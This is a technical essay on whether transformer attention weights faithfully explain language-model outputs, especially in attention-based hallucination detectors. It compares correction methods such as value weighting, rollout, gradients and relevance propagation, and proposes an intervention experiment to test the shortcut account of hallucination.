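Recent research has not settled whether attention weights explain the output of large language models. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls earlier attempts to resolve the question inconclusive. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention in transformers are mistaken, but they defend a corrected measure that keeps only the effective part of the attention weights. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, score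 input tokens by how consistently they receive the most attention across layers, and report that this is about as faithful as more complex methods. Those methods are also imperfect, so the comparison doesn't show how faithful any of them is.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the earlier studies mostly tested classifiers. It proposes testing models that generate text more directly, by redistributing 16% to 24% of the attention mass and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

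The objection about mixed vectors applies to transformers at least as strongly as to LSTMs, because every layer mixes information between tokens again. In a model that generates text, a token's vector can contain information from any earlier token. If the question comes after the triples, the question's vectors may already contain "Spielberg" by the middle layers. A head that attends to the question could then pass on the director's name while giving the directing triple almost no weight, so a low path score would not prove that the model ignored the path.

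The algebraic objections also apply to each head, and deeper models have many more layers after a given head that can amplify, cancel or reverse its contribution.

The finding that very different weights can produce the same output may apply less well to language models, because it came mainly from classifiers with two possible answers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and Serrano and Smith warn that with so many options, almost any change might alter the choice. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights had more effect on the questions about CNN articles, where the model had to pick a name from the text. Copying "Steven Spielberg" from a triple is more like that task than like judging a review.

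Transformers can sometimes perform well without meaningful attention patterns. Lopardo and colleagues describe research on transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, in which one layer's attention could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high. In another study, a transformer learning which words belong to the same topic did almost as well with equal attention weights, because other parts of the model compensated.

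The objection that a classifier may not need attention can apply to an LSTM, which carries information between words without it. In a standard transformer, only the attention heads do this, so the objection doesn't apply to the model as a whole. The objection can still apply to single heads, so showing that a head's weights matter requires checking what happens when they change.

### Predicting an error and explaining it

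A hallucination score can predict errors without explaining them. It is predictive if it differs between right and wrong answers on new questions, but it explains an error only if the attention it measures helped to produce that error. The imaginary system that highlights punctuation would detect errors very well, and so would any score that rises with the difficulty of the question.

Attention can also explain a particular error without predicting errors in general. Suppose a model says the director of *Jaws* was born in Orange because several heads copied the town's name from the triple about Roy Scheider. The attention on that triple would explain much of the error. But the same heads might copy "Cincinnati" from the correct triple with equally concentrated attention, so concentration would not distinguish the wrong answer from the right one.

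A high AUC is therefore not evidence that attention explains hallucination, nor do the 2019 experiments justify rejecting a detector that works. Someone who only wants to flag doubtful answers doesn't need to resolve the dispute. It matters when a developer uses the detector's score to decide what to fix, for example by training a model to spread its attention more widely.

Another weakness of the path score as an explanation is that it depends on the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the correct answer to judge faithfulness. A faithful explanation of the answer "Orange" would have to identify the triples about Roy Scheider, and the path score doesn't single them out.

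### The path score and causal language

In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues concede that attention weights "are not faithful explanations of model decisions", but say the weights give useful insight into how a model routes information. The second claim is reasonable for a single head, since its weights set the proportions in which it combines the value vectors. The first is stronger than the evidence supports. Li and colleagues cite all three experimental papers from 2019 for it, although in one of them Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention had not been ruled out as an explanation.

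Much of the paper's language doesn't fit this concession. The abstract says hallucinations "arise from systematic internal dynamics", the first of which is attention concentrating on shortcuts. The section defining the score says over-reliance on the path indicates that the model is bypassing verification, "leading to hallucination". A later passage says the score "serves to modulate" the type of failure. If attention weights don't faithfully explain a model's decisions, a high average weight on the path can't show that the model skipped a check, let alone that skipping it caused the error.

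Some of these statements are hypotheses, and the paper is often more careful in its results section, where it describes the scores as "associated" with hallucination. It describes its analysis as observational and correlational in the limitations section, but presents the causal account as a finding in the abstract. The paper also argues from its small p-values that hallucinations are not random errors, but longer paths or harder questions could produce equally small p-values without any shortcut.

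The paper also describes its scores as enabling "practical intervention", but it builds a detector, which reads the model's internals and leaves the answer unchanged. Its data show only that wrong answers had higher path scores on average. To show that attention to the path causes errors, researchers would have to change that attention while keeping the question and the facts the same, and see whether the answers change.

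## Testing whether the attended tokens shaped the answer

A large attention weight on a fact doesn't guarantee that the fact shaped the answer. Tests that use numbers the model computes anyway take the least compute, but the most convincing tests change the attention and record what happens to the answer.

### Multiplying weights by value size

The size of a token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times the length of its value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using this product instead of the raw weight in 2020, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, later compared it with other methods. In this invented example, a head is helping to name the director of *Jaws*:

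| Token | Weight | Value length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "Spielberg" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The first token has four times the weight of "Spielberg" but contributes only a fifth as much.

The same correction can change a path score. In an earlier example, the first token took 0.60 of the attention, the question and instructions 0.15, the path triple 0.15 and the other triples 0.10, so the whole-input path score was −0.70. If the first token's value vector has a length of 0.05 and all the others have a length of 1, the path triple supplies 35% of the total contribution and the score rises to −0.30. A program can make this correction without deciding which tokens count as sinks. This is useful because some sinks may matter. The ones SinkProbe relies on seem to have unusually large value vectors.

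Multiplying each token's attention weight by the length of its value vector takes little extra computation, since a model normally keeps the value vectors of earlier tokens in memory while it writes. But length does not measure direction, so tokens with large products can still cancel each other out. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.2 and their value vectors are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each has a product of 0.40, but together they add nothing to the output.

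A program can account for direction by measuring how much of each token's contribution points the same way as the head's total output. In the first worked example, "Spielberg", "directed" and "Jaws" had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Measured this way, they supply 74%, 12% and 14% of the output. "Jaws" contributes more than "directed" with little more than a third of its weight, because its value vector is longer and lies closer to the direction of the output. This measure covers only the head's output, which later layers can still amplify or erase.

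### Following information across layers

In Li and colleagues' prompts, the triples come before the question, so a head can pick up a fact indirectly by attending to the question. Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to trace such indirect routes. It multiplies the attention weights along every path between two tokens and adds up the results.

For each layer, the program averages the attention weights over the heads. It then gives half of the total weight to these averages and the other half to the token itself, to represent the skip connection. Finally, it multiplies the resulting matrices for all the layers together.

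Take two layers and three positions: a triple, the question, and the step at which the model chooses its answer. The numbers are invented.

| Layer and position | Weight on triple | Weight on question | Weight on answer step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, question | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Layer 1, answer step | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, answer step | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Adding the skip connection turns these rows into (0.40, 0.60, 0), (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) and (0.05, 0.40, 0.55). The triple comes first in the text, so it can attend only to itself. The rollout from the answer step to the triple is then

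0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24

The last layer gives the triple a weight of 0.10, but rollout attributes 24% of the final vector to it. Two-thirds of that share comes through the question, and a path score computed from the last layer's weights would miss that part.

Attention sinks are a serious problem for rollout in models that generate text. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every later token gives it 0.60 of its attention in each layer, then after the halving, each layer moves 30% of the remaining share to the first token. After 32 layers, the other tokens together keep 0.7³², or about 0.001%. To avoid this, a program would have to remove the sink or include the value lengths before multiplying the layers.

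Attention rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks. It assumes that the skip connection has a half share in every layer, though the true share in a given layer may be far from half. It also cannot show that a token counted against an answer, because multiplying and adding positive weights never produces a negative number.

### Adding a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a fact made an answer less likely. For example, the triple about Roy Scheider's birthplace might make "Cincinnati" less likely, but its attention weight wouldn't show this.

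One way to recover the direction is to multiply each weight by its gradient, which is how much the answer's score would change if that weight increased slightly. With α_i for the weight on token *i* and *y* for the score, the signed importance is

α_i × ∂y/∂α_i

If the Scheider triple has an attention weight of 0.3, and the score for "Cincinnati" drops at a rate of 2 per unit of weight, the triple's signed importance is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6.

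Liu and colleagues devised a test of whether an explanation correctly identifies if a token raises or lowers the model's confidence in its answer. They removed the token that the explanation ranked highest and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. They counted a violation if the explanation had given the token a positive value but confidence rose, or a negative value but confidence fell.

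They applied the test to nine explanation methods. The results below come from two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, that answer questions about images by choosing from a fixed list of answers. The last column gives the model's average loss of confidence after removing the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. A larger loss means the method found tokens with more influence on the answer.

| Explanation method | Violations | Loss of confidence |
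|---|---|---|
| Random values | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × value length, last layer | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 21.2% | 0.318 |

Removing the tokens with high raw attention lowered the model's confidence far more than removing random ones, so raw attention did identify influential tokens. But in 45% of cases, the token with the most attention had been lowering the model's confidence in its answer. Accounting for value length improved both figures only slightly. The tokens identified by rollout were less influential than those identified by the last layer's raw weights, so following attention through the layers does not always improve the results. Attention times gradient across all layers performed best on both measures, though it was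 still wrong about whether a token raised or lowered confidence in about one in five cases.

A further comparison shows that the gradient helps both by labelling the direction of a token's effect and by selecting different tokens. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which simpler classifiers rated from one to five, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Using only the gradient's sign reduced this to 16%. The sign doesn't change which token ranks highest, so this improvement comes entirely from labelling direction. Using only the gradient's size reduced the rate to 15%. Size is never negative and so can't show direction, which means this improvement must come from selecting different tokens. Using both reduced the rate to 2%.

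Violations also became more common for almost every method when Liu and colleagues added layers to their simpler classifiers. Current language models have dozens of layers, so there is little reason to expect raw weights to do better in them, but the study did not include a model that generates text. It also tested only the highest-ranked token. The tokens ranked just below it often affected the prediction in the direction the explanation indicated.

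Gradients can also miss influential tokens, because they measure the effect of a tiny change. If a model gives "Cincinnati" a probability of 99.9%, a small change in any attention weight hardly moves that probability, and the gradient can be close to zero even for the triple that determined the answer. Taking the gradient of the answer's score before the final softmax reduces this problem. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass through the network, which takes more time and memory than reading the attention weights.

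A signed version of the path score would be a simple first check. It would add up the signed importance of all the path tokens, with *y* defined as the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If the total is usually positive when the model answers wrongly, attention to the path favoured the right answer, and it would be hard to attribute the error to that attention.

### Tracing relevance back through the network

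Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the chosen token and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. If an output of 3 is the sum of 4 from one input and −1 from another, those inputs receive 4/3 and −1/3 of its relevance. The shares sum to 1 at every layer, and each prompt token ends up with a total that can be positive or negative.

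Attention needs a special rule because both the weights and the value vectors shape a head's output. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule that splits the relevance equally between the two. In the "Spielberg directed Jaws" example, the first entry of the output was 0.755, with 0.665 from "Spielberg" and 0.090 from "Jaws". If all the relevance is on that entry, the value vector of "Spielberg" receives 0.665/(2 × 0.755) = 0.44 and that of "Jaws" receives 0.06. The other half goes to the attention weights and then to the queries and keys that produced them. Relevance tracing can therefore give some indication of why a head attended to a token, as well as what it copied.

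Hu and colleagues call the method faithful partly because the total relevance stays constant. That property alone is weak evidence, because dividing the relevance equally among all the tokens would also keep the total constant and would reveal nothing. The shares can also become unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, if an output of 0.01 comes from 5.00 and −4.99, the two inputs receive relevances of 500 and −499. Liu and colleagues tested an older form of LRP that used only the last layer's heads, and its violation rate was 46.1%, about the same as for random values. Combining relevance with gradients across the layers reduced this to 26.5%.

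Hu and colleagues turned relevance tracing into a hallucination detector called SIRG. It divides the supplied text and the answer into fragments, mostly sentences or lines. For each answer fragment, it averages the relevance patterns of only the content words, such as nouns, verbs and names. It then scores the link from each earlier fragment by the highest relevance of any token in that fragment. SIRG keeps the strongest links and gives the linked text and the answer fragment to a small language model trained to judge whether they agree. SIRG flags the whole answer if the share of suspect fragments exceeds a chosen threshold.

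The idea behind it is similar to that of Lookback Lens. Hu and colleagues report that hallucinated fragments draw more on the model's earlier output and less on the supplied text. In one example, an answer about sesame seeds cited the second passage for its advice to make sesame milk by grinding the seeds and adding water. Human annotators marked the method as not directly stated in any passage. The traced relevance came mostly from the first and third passages and from the model's earlier output. However, the first passage does mention making sesame milk, so some of that relevance may point to a real source for the claim, and the error may lie in the citation and the added detail.

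The table gives SIRG's F1 scores alongside those of LRP4RAG, an earlier detector that uses relevance without grouping tokens into fragments.

| Answers tested | LRP4RAG | SIRG |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-7B | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| RAGTruth, Llama-13B | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 89.7% |

GPT-4 labelled the Dolly answers by comparing them with reference answers.

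These F1 scores may not be comparable, because F1 depends on which class counts as positive, and the paper may not use the same class for every method. The paper labels correct answers as 1, and its discussion of the threshold refers to recall for correct answers. If correct answers are also the positive class in SIRG's scores, a program that called every answer correct would already score about 75% on the Llama-13B set, where 590 of the 989 answers are correct. Some of the rival methods' scores seem to treat hallucinated answers as positive. One method has a precision of 43.0% and a recall of 89.5% on that set, which is plausible if the positive class is hallucinated answers, about 40% of the set, but would be worse than guessing if it were correct answers.

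It is also unclear how much the relevance contributes. The small language model reads the text of the fragments, and its earlier training taught it to judge whether two texts agree. Selecting the fragments by shared words might work nearly as well, but the paper does not compare its method with one like that. Hu and colleagues give no running times, but they acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation, because it needs a backward pass for every token in the answer.

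One experiment tested the relevance scores by changing the input for 100 RAGTruth answers. It added fragments to an empty context in order of relevance, then, in a second test, removed fragments from the least relevant to the most relevant. The most relevant fragments had the largest effect on the model's final vectors and on the probability of the answer text, and the ranking did clearly better than a random order. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about each fragment's influence. But a random order is easy to beat, and the experiment does not show whether relevance scores predict influence better than raw attention does.

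### Deleting tokens and changing attention

The tests so far estimate a token's influence from an unchanged run of the model. An intervention measures it by changing something and running the model again. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing a token:

- deleting it from the text, which shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it
- replacing it with a neutral mask token, or with a vector of zeros for part of an image
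- setting the attention to it to zero while leaving the text as it was

Deleting and replacing tokens both have side effects. Deleting "Spielberg" from a triple leaves an incomplete line of a kind the model may never have seen in training. Replacing it makes the result depend on the replacement, so Lopardo and colleagues recommend choosing it carefully.

When attention to a token is blocked, whether the token seems to help or hurt the answer can depend on whether the remaining weights are rescaled. Suppose a head's output determines the score for "Cincinnati". The triple with Spielberg's birthplace has a weight of 0.5 and supports the answer with a strength of 4. The directing triple has a weight of 0.3 and a strength of 1, and the other tokens have a combined weight of 0.2 and no effect. The score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3. Setting the directing triple's weight to zero reduces the score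 to 2.0, so the triple seems to help. But if the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to 1, the score rises to 2.0/0.7 ≈ 2.86, and the triple seems to hurt.

Without rescaling, the experiment measures the effect of removing the triple's contribution, whereas rescaling replaces that contribution with the average of the tokens that take over its weight. Blocking attention before the softmax always rescales the remaining weights, so researchers need to report where in the calculation they applied the block. Rescaling may also explain some of the violations in the faithfulness test, because a token that weakly supports the answer can look harmful when its weight passes to tokens that support it more strongly.

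Deleting a triple from the prompt removes it for every later token. If a program only blocks attention from the answer step to the triple, the answer step can still get information about the triple from question tokens that attended to it earlier. An unchanged answer after blocking therefore doesn't prove that the triple was irrelevant. To remove this indirect source as well, the program would have to block attention from the question tokens to the triple.

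A simpler experiment needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on closed models. A researcher can change "Cincinnati" to "Phoenix" in the triple about Spielberg's birthplace and ask the question again. If the answer changes to "Phoenix", the model used the triple. The edited prompt is still normal text. The experiment can't identify the attention heads involved or show whether slightly less attention to the triple would have changed the answer.

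Steering changes the amount of attention without removing it. Adding ln *b* to the match scores for a set of tokens before the softmax changes their combined weight from *m* to

m′ = b × m / (1 − m + b × m)

With *b* = 2, a weight of 0.15 rises to 0.26, and the weights on all other tokens shrink in proportion. With *b* = 0.5, the same weight falls to 0.08. As *b* approaches zero, so does the weight, and steering becomes equivalent to blocking.

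ReDeEP's experiments come closest to applying such methods to hallucination. They added noise to selected copying heads, which made truthful responses less likely. But noise disrupts everything a head attends to, so the result can't show whether attention to a particular fact helps or harms.

### The missing test for the path score

No published experiment on the path score changes the model's attention. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that one-hop questions make it possible to establish clear causal relationships, but they only compared scores with answers. In 2026, Li and colleagues suggested that interventions could clarify how models ground their answers in the supplied facts. Their shuffling test altered the prompts, but they don't report whether the answers changed.

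The missing test would reuse their film questions, prompts of 20 triples and freely available models such as Qwen3-8B. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so the original answers are easy to reproduce. A few changes would remove known problems:

- Use questions with one correct answer and paths of equal length.
- Put the path triples in random places in the list.
- Have a person check the reference answers.
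- Include questions that the path alone can answer and questions that need other facts, such as which of a director's films came out first.

Comparison questions are important because, if the shortcut account is right, too much attention to the path should do the most harm when the answer depends on other triples.

The program would change attention at the position just before the first token of the name, where the model chooses that token. In separate runs, it would change attention to the path triples, to a random set of other triples with the same number of tokens, and to the first token of the prompt. The runs with random triples would show the effect of raising or lowering attention to any facts of that length. The runs with the first token of the prompt would show the effect of disturbing the weights without favouring a fact.

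Each target should gain or lose the same amount of attention, which requires a different *b* for each. For example, if the path has a weight of 0.15, the other triples 0.05 and the first token 0.60, raising each by 0.10 requires *b* to be about 1.9, 3.4 and 1.6, respectively. These weights are averages across heads that may differ, so the program should also record how much attention moved in each head.

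Even with equal changes, raising attention to the path takes weight from everything else, including the first token and the question. The shortcut account concerns the balance between the path and the other triples, so the most direct test is to move attention between them while keeping their total constant. If the path has 0.15 and the other triples have 0.10, moving 0.05 from the path to the other triples leaves the path with 0.10 and the others with 0.15, and every weight outside the triples stays the same.

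Completely blocking an attention path can show whether the model needs it, but not whether the model relies on it too much. The path carries the evidence for the answer, so accuracy should fall without it even if the shortcut account is right. For that account to hold, accuracy must be highest at some moderate level of attention, and wrong answers must occur above that level. Testing this requires raising and lowering attention by several small amounts.

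On two-hop questions, the published average path scores of wrong and right answers differed by 0.092, or 4.6 percentage points in the path's share of attention if path and non-path attention sum to 1. Moving about 5 points of attention between the path and the other triples would therefore give a typical wrong answer about the same path share as a typical right one. On one-hop questions, the gap was only about 0.3 points, and a change that small probably wouldn't correct many answers.

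**What to measure.** For each question, the program would compare the right answer with one fixed wrong answer. When the model was originally wrong, this would be its own answer, as long as it gave the name of an entity. When it was right, the comparison would be the most probable wrong name of the same type in the prompt, such as another town. The measure is

M = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

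When a name has several tokens, P is the product of its tokens' probabilities, taken in turn, and the change in attention should stay in place for all of them. The table shows three possible results of reducing attention to the path for a question the model had answered wrongly.

| Result | P(right) | P(wrong) | M | Change in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 | – |
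| Right answer gains | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Right answer loses | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.95 | −1.25 |
| Both answers collapse | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.69 | 0 |

In the last row, M has not changed, but the model now gives 91% of its probability to tokens other than the two names. The intervention has damaged the output without affecting the choice between the names. Reporting both names' probabilities along with M would reveal this.

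**What the results would mean.** The shortcut account and the simpler view that the path is just useful evidence predict opposite results for wrong answers:

| Change in attention | If the path is a harmful shortcut | If the path is useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From path to other triples | Right answer gains | Right answer loses |
| From other triples to path | Right answer loses | Right answer gains |
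| From other triples to first token | Right answer loses | Little change, or a gain if those triples suggested the wrong name |
| From path to first token | At most a small gain | Right answer loses |

The shortcut account would have strong support if moving attention from the path to the other triples made the right answer more likely, moving it back made the right answer less likely, and both effects were larger on questions that need those other facts. Moving the same amount of attention away from the random triples should not produce the same gain. Moving attention away from the path should also correct more answers than it breaks. If it corrected 40 of 200 wrong answers but broke 100 of 800 right ones, training the model to attend less to the path would make it worse overall.

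The account would be hard to defend if reducing attention to the path usually made the right answer less likely, even when the model had answered wrongly with a high path score. The correlation in the published results would then need another explanation, such as harder questions having longer paths.

If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the question's tokens may have collected the answer from the path in earlier layers, or other heads may have compensated. The program should therefore repeat the test while also changing attention from the question to the path, separately for early, middle and late layers. It should also test blocking all the triples at both stages. A null result for small changes would count against the shortcut account only if this stronger intervention changed many answers.

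A null result may only mean that the test used too few questions to detect an effect. If the change in M has a standard deviation of 1 across questions, the test needs about 800 questions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.1. The two-hop comparison of path scores seems to have used roughly 400, so the new test would need a larger sample.

An intervention can push a model into states that it never enters in normal use. Forcing all 32 heads in a layer to give a triple half of their attention would produce vectors unlike any that the next layer received during training. A wrong answer might then only show that the intervention disrupted the model. The first-token and random-triple runs help to detect general damage, but attention to a sink such as the first token may be especially important for keeping the vectors stable, so changing it could be more disruptive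 than changing attention to a fact.

Keeping each head's attention within the range it shows on unchanged questions would reduce this risk. One could also copy a head's attention weights from a run without intervention, such as one where rewording the question reduced attention on the path. The triples and the answer position would have to line up in the two prompts, and the copied weights might still be unusual in combination with the other heads. If small shifts, copied weights and edited facts all changed the answers in the same direction, the effect would be unlikely to be an artefact of one particular intervention.
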